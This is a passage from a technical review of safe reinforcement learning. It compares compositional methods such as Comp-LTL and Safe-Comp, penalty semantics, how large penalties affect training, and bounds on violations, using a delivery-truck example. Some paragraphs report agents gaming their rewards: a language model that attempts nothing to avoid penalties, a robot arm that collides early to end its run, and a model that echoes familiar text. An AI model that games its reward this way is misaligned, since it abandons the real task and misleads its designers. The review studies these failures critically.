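Bergeron and colleagues sketch proofs that in the resulting graph every policy leads to exactly one region, that the agent can follow every link, and that any plan the search finds satisfies the task. They do not prove that the search finds a plan whenever one exists, and deleting tied labels could remove the only valid plan.

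This use fits the original argument for minimum violation, since the policies can work without information about the longer plan. The planner also enforces some of the constraints that prioritized safety would otherwise enforce. If the task forbids residential zones at all times, the search rejects every plan that visits one, so the policies need no special penalty for them.

The tests of Comp-LTL used a small grid of coloured shapes and four tasks. Training a policy for minimum violation took about 32% longer than training one for reachability alone. With the minimum-violation policies, Comp-LTL completed all four tasks without picking up an undesired label. With reachability-only policies, the same planner picked up one undesired label and failed one task. A method that trains a new policy for each task picked up three undesired labels. Comp-LTL needed less than a tenth of a second to plan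 for a new task, while the retraining method took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours.

Four tasks are too few for a reliable comparison of safety, and the retraining method, run with default settings, failed to learn one of them. The difference in planning time is more convincing, although Comp-LTL has the advantage of a map of the regions. Its plans can be longer than necessary because the search counts regions visited rather than steps.

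### Switching between a direct and a safe policy

*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, which Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall presented at a workshop in May 2026, takes a different approach. Its system, Safe-Comp, learns two policies for each label. The direct policy takes the shortest path to the label and ignores everything on the way. The safe policy is penalized for entering any other labelled region. The agent follows the direct policy until the next step would enter a forbidden region or return to a state it has already visited, which could trap it in an endless loop. It then switches to the safe policy, and switches back once the danger has passed.

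In a grid of nine rooms, the agent had to reach one corner without entering another. The shortest safe path had 25 steps. Safe-Comp took 28, and the safe policy alone took 30 because it also avoided a room that the task did not forbid. Safe-Comp took three extra steps because the agent switched only at the last moment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn to anticipate the switch. For longer tasks, a planner chooses the order of goals much as in Comp-LTL, but minimizes the number of steps.

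When tasks are combined, "or" is still the maximum of the values, but "not" is the maximum over all other labels, and "and" is the sum of the values. Chen and colleagues note that averaging values can give poor results for "and", but a sum ranks actions exactly as an average does. In the example with three plants, suppose the agent learns one value per label, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9. For T ∧ H, the sum is 1.56 for a step towards the {H} plant and 1.39 for a step towards {T, H}, so the truck sets off in the wrong direction. In Chen and colleagues' test with overlapping regions, the policy did lead to the overlap.

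Safe-Comp assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the map does not change after training. It also requires unlabelled space between the regions the agent must reach and those it must avoid, because the safe policy does not learn to avoid one part of a connected labelled block on the way to another.

The combined policy matches neither semantics. It avoids forbidden regions but does not limit other labels, so a truck with a free choice would drive through any number of commercial zones to save a step. Chen and colleagues guarantee safety only where the safe policy is safe. In the truck example, every road crosses some labelled zone, so the safe policy incurs a penalty on either route. The penalty is the same for every label, and the policy's training does not favour Route 2 over Route 1. The truck could therefore switch to its safe policy at the edge of the residential zone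 and still drive in.

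## What agents learn from these penalties

The guarantees so far apply to the optimal policy under each set of penalties. Training only approximates that policy, and penalties that rank the routes correctly in theory can make it harder to learn. The direct evidence on minimum violation and prioritized safety comes from three small test beds, but other experiments show how large penalties affect training.

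### Three test beds

Leahy and colleagues used the following environments:

| Environment | Observation | Actions | Method | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | row and column | four directions and "stay" | value iteration | none, since the method calculates the values |
| Item-collection grid | image | four directions | DQN | up to 2 million without penalties, up to 2 million with them, then 20,000–60,000 on crowded layouts |
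| Physics simulator | 96 numbers resembling laser scans | a force in two dimensions | TD3 | up to 4 million on random layouts, then 1 million on the layout shown |

Value iteration computes the Q-values from the known rules of the environment, so the policies in the small grid are optimal. DQN trains a neural network to predict Q-values from experience. TD3 extends this to continuous actions by training another network to output the action. In all three environments, the agent combined its learned tasks without further training.

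The DQN agent trained in three stages. It first learned to reach items without penalties, using about half of the two million steps allotted. It then trained with penalties on random layouts for less than a million steps. Items on random layouts tend to lie far apart, so the last and by far the shortest stage used closely spaced ones. That stage matters most for distinguishing the semantics, because they differ only where undesired regions block every pure path.

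The TD3 agent trained with penalties from the start because a curriculum did not seem to help. It used a separate policy for each goal, which worked better than a single shared policy.

In the small grid, the results matched the definitions, apart from the chattering described earlier. These tests included the pair of maps on which minimum violation went through region D and prioritized safety went through region E. They check the calculations, but they can't show whether an agent would learn the same behaviour by trial and error.

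The paper shows example paths taken by the learning agents. In the image grid, the agent followed a pure path to a square, a minimum-violation path to a blue item that was not a circle, and, with purple items forbidden, a prioritized-safety path to a square. In the simulator, it went to the nearest sphere, or to the nearest non-purple sphere when purple was forbidden. When asked for "a sphere or something not purple", it went to a blue box. In the remaining task, it avoided the other objects on its way to a blue sphere. As the paper describes them, none of the four simulator tasks forced the agent through an undesired region, so they do not show the two semantics leading to different behaviour.

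Leahy and colleagues give too few examples to support their conclusion that the approach generalizes well to neural networks. They tuned the learning rate and picked the best policies from four random seeds. If each training run had only a 30% chance of success, at least one of four would still succeed 76% of the time. The TD3 agent also spent its last million training steps on the layout used in the demonstration, so its paths are weak evidence of how it would perform on new layouts. Above all, the paper reports no violation rates, so readers cannot tell whether the trained agents entered a forbidden region once in ten trips or once in ten thousand.

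Results for a similar task suggest that the rate may not be negligible. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and tested each of five seeds in 4,096 situations. Their best agents hit the obstacle in 4.8% of runs with one arm and 2.5% with another.

### The cost of training for every combination

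Leahy and colleagues also estimated how much training their method saves. They measured how long one policy took to converge, then multiplied that time by the number of policies each approach needs. They counted a policy as converged when its average evaluation reward settled within 3% of the highest reward seen in training. The counts below follow from their description, assuming that a prioritized-safety agent learns every possible set of forbidden labels.

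| Basic tasks | Minimum violation | Prioritized safety | One policy per distinct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 65,536 |

At two million steps per policy, four basic tasks would take 8 million steps under minimum violation, 38 million under prioritized safety, and 131 billion if every combination had its own policy. Covering every prohibition therefore takes nearly five times as much training as minimum violation. Leahy and colleagues call the extra training for negated tasks negligible at this scale, and it is negligible compared with 131 billion steps.

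The comparison also overstates the benefit of both semantics, because no dispatcher needs 65,536 tasks. If ten formulas cover all the trips, ten ordinary policies may well take less time to train than 19 extended ones. The estimate is also extrapolated from training time alone, so it doesn't show how well the combined policies would behave.

### Why large penalties slow learning

Leahy and colleagues found that the penalties made it harder for policies to converge, and that a very large multiplier lengthens training. One reason is the size of the penalties. With η = 20, an untrained truck that drives through five residential zones and stops at the wrong plant loses 240, while the goal reward may be only 2. The worst termination penalty is 800. Under minimum violation, Route 1 and Route 2 differ by 2.7, so a network whose estimates are off by 1% of 800, or 8, cannot reliably distinguish them.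 At η = 41 the worst penalty is almost 6,900, so the same relative error is more harmful.

Rare feedback is another obstacle. An agent receives no entry penalty until it enters the zone, so it has to enter, often many times, to learn to stay out. The goal reward can be just as hard to find. In Weihing and Eivazi's task, an arm moving at random had a 0.006% chance of touching the one-centimetre target and needed about two million steps on average to earn its first reward. An agent trained with that reward alone never learned the task.

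Until the agent finds the goal, it receives only penalties, so the best behaviour it has found is the one penalized least, which can mean doing nothing useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. They trained a language model to write formal proofs and penalized each failed step, with no reward for finishing. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs because the model could avoid penalties by attempting nothing.

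The trap comes more from the missing reward than from the penalty itself. In another experiment, Li and Shi trained a smaller model to carry out tasks with shell commands, using a reward for success and a penalty for destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Success stayed at roughly 10% with or without the penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that are good at their task. The full method also rewards the compliant action and starts from a few demonstrations. Without these additions, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

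An agent can also reduce its total penalty by ending the run early. When Weihing and Eivazi added a small penalty for acceleration, the arm moved more smoothly. When the penalty was larger, the arm learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the run and stopped the penalties.

The large termination penalties in the penalty hierarchy guard against this. But if running out of time carries no penalty, an agent that has not yet found the plant can still limit its total penalty by driving back and forth. The first stage of the DQN curriculum helps here because the agent learns to reach the goal before the penalties are introduced.

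### What happens when designers raise the penalty

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an older, undated experiment from Weights & Biases, varied the penalty in SafeLife, a benchmark based on the Game of Life. The agent has to create patterns of cells, remove them or find an exit, and it incurs the penalty for disturbing other patterns on the way.

- **Removing patterns.** Below a penalty coefficient of about 0.35, its exact value made little difference. Above that, the agent soon gave up its task, and only then did the damage fall. No value gave both good performance and safety.
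- **Creating patterns.** Agents earned a fairly high reward or did little damage, but never both. Every agent in the sweep scored worse than one that did nothing.
- **Finding the exit.** Larger penalties reduced the damage but left a good deal of it. No agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones.

No penalty worked in the last task, which is the closest to the truck's choice between commercial and residential zones. But the agent had to learn which patterns were fragile, whereas the truck receives labels. The sweep is evidence that the problem can occur, but learning methods have since improved, so it is weaker evidence that the problem persists.

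In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars it could not see. The arm could pass through the pillars, but doing so incurred a penalty of 0.2 per step. Hao raised this penalty to 5 and then 10, with ten training runs for each, and compared the results with a penalty that starts 8 centimetres from a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer. The pillars had a radius of 3 centimetres in training and up to 5.5 centimetres in the tests.

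| Collision penalty | Smallest clearance in training layout | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 plus graded penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty 25-fold had almost no effect. A 50-fold increase cut the collision rate at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the share of safe successes did not rise because the arm reached the goal in only about 91% of runs, down from 99%. With ten runs, this drop may be partly chance, but it would be expected if a large penalty makes an agent hesitant.

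The poor results with thick pillars have a different cause. A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so the best policy passes as close as it can. Both of Leahy and colleagues' semantics also treat all distances outside a forbidden area alike. A truck that drives along the edge of a residential zone commits no violation, but if the zone later grows by one street, the same route enters it.

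A penalty that is too small can also seem large enough if training stops too early. In *BXRL* (2026), a simulated driver first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. After four million steps, it began to speed up and collided more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties.

*RLNVR* (2025) describes a language-model project in which several penalties added up to more than the reward, and the model learned to echo familiar text. The project cut the penalties by 60–75%, and the paper recommends, as a rule of thumb, keeping their sum below half the typical reward. The evidence is anecdotal, not from a controlled test. A designer who followed this rule could not use the penalty hierarchy at all, because the penalty for a single residential entry is twenty times the goal reward of 2.

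Large penalties do not always fail. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) compared several ways of training safe agents in six simulated environments. One method learned a safety penalty from computer-generated preferences that reflected only the true safety rule, then added it to the task reward. On average, it earned as much reward as a method that knew the rule, and committed about 1% as many violations as an agent trained on the task alone. When the preferences mixed safety with the simulated users' other goals, the result depended heavily on the weight given to the learned term. The method's success therefore depended on a clean safety signal, which labels provide.

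### Replacing a sparse penalty with a graded one

If an agent learns too little from entering a zone, the designer can penalize it for coming close. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) does this for a small wheeled robot that steers by laser scans, using rules such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward". When a rule covers the robot's situation, the method samples many similar situations and checks what the current policy would do in each. The penalty is the share of these samples in which the policy would break the rule.

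This penalty reflects how risky the agent's behavior is around a state, not only whether it has just crashed. Calculating it exactly took more than two and a half minutes, too slow to use during training. An estimate from 100 sampled situations took about 0.05 seconds and differed from the exact result by 0.7% on average.

Marchesini and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested the best policies in an unfamiliar room, where the robot could pass through obstacles at a cost:

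| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Graded penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Separate cost limit | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The graded penalty led to 20% more goals at 30% lower cost than the ordinary penalty. The trained policies' total violation score on the three main rules fell from 0.44 to 0.31 in the room with moving obstacles, but only from 1.21 to 1.11 with fixed obstacles. Someone has to write the rules, although the method automatically adds a simple one whenever the robot has an accident that no rule covers.

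Hao's graded penalty also sped up learning. Half of the runs had stopped colliding by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without the graded penalty, the median run took 127,500 steps to stop colliding, and nine of 30 runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000.

A graded penalty changes the best policy, though. Hao's arm took a path about 19% longer and reached the farthest goals less often. For the truck, a penalty for driving near homes could make a violation-free path through a narrow gap between two zones score worse than a route that enters a shop-lined street. The agent would then follow neither semantics. Potential-based shaping, which HPRS uses, avoids changing the best policy. A designer could also use the graded penalty early in training and remove it later, but the agent might then drift back to the edge of the zone.

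### A bound for imperfect policies

Lin and Brown offer a way to reason about agents that have not learned the best policy. Suppose a policy's expected return falls short of the optimum by at most δ, and each violation costs K. Their Theorem A.7 states that

expected violations ≤ δ / K.

If an agent runs up to m such policies one after another, the bound becomes the sum of their shortfalls divided by K, which is at most m times the largest shortfall divided by K. The proof uses the worst case, in which violations account for the whole shortfall and each one contributes K to it.

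The theorem assumes that the best policy commits no violations, so a safe path must exist. It also requires K to be large enough that every safe run scores higher than every unsafe one. Lin and Brown show that this holds if K exceeds 2L times the largest ordinary reward or penalty for a single step, where L is the length of a run. The factor of 2 covers the case in which the safe run loses that amount at every step and the unsafe run gains it.

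Even so, the bound is slightly too low because it ignores the other penalties that a violation avoids. For example, a prioritized-safety truck with η = 20 that always drives Route 1 gets a total of −40.5, which is 35.3 below the −5.2 for Route 2. With K = 40, the theorem gives a bound of 0.88 residential entries per trip, but the truck makes one on every trip. The shorter route saves 4.7 in other penalties, so the shortfall is smaller than K.

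The repair is simple. Let G be the most that any policy can gain over the best safe policy on everything except violations. A policy with N expected violations then has a shortfall of at least KN − G, so

expected violations ≤ (δ + G) / K.

For the truck, this gives (35.3 + 4.7)/40 = 1, which is exactly right. The correction has little effect when K is much larger than G.

The bound makes a large penalty look attractive, since doubling K halves the limit if δ stays the same. But δ probably does not stay the same. Suppose, leaving G aside, that training falls short by 10 at K = 40, which allows 0.25 residential entries per trip. Raising η to 41 makes K about 168:

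| Shortfall at the larger penalty | Residential entries allowed per trip |
|---|---|
| 10, as before | 0.06 |
| 42, in proportion to K | 0.25 |
| 100, faster than K | 0.59 |

So a larger penalty helps only if the training error grows more slowly than the penalty. Hao's results are loosely consistent with slower error growth, since a 50-fold penalty reduced collisions about sixfold at the training size. But Hao did not measure δ, and the bound is an upper limit, so the true relation could differ. Yang and colleagues' unsuccessful experiment with large weights for crashes suggests the opposite.

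Minimum violation needs a modified bound. Where no pure path exists, even the best policy enters undesired regions, so the formula can limit only the entries beyond the unavoidable ones. At η = 20, the penalty for each extra entry is only 2, so a shortfall of 10 allows five of them. Smaller penalties may make learning easier, but they allow more extra entries for the same shortfall.

Prioritized safety has this weakness among its lower-priority penalties. A shortfall of 10 is small next to the penalty of 40 for each residential entry, but it leaves room for five unnecessary commercial entries or a detour of 100 steps. If the large penalties set the scale of the network's errors, as seems likely, the agent may learn to avoid homes but still choose badly among the remaining routes. A designer who checks only whether the agent enters forbidden regions would miss these bad choices.

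The bound also does not measure whether the truck delivers its load. A chattering truck may stay within any limit on violations because it never enters a residential zone, but also never deliver its load. The theorem covers policies that run in sequence, so it does not guarantee that two well-trained policies remain close to the optimum when the agent takes the minimum of their values.

Using the bound requires the optimum, which is rarely known when learning is necessary. Value iteration can compute it for a small enough grid. Elsewhere, it is easier to run the trained agent and count the labels it produces. If 1,000 independent test trips include no residential entry, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 real trips would include one, provided that the test trips resemble the real ones.
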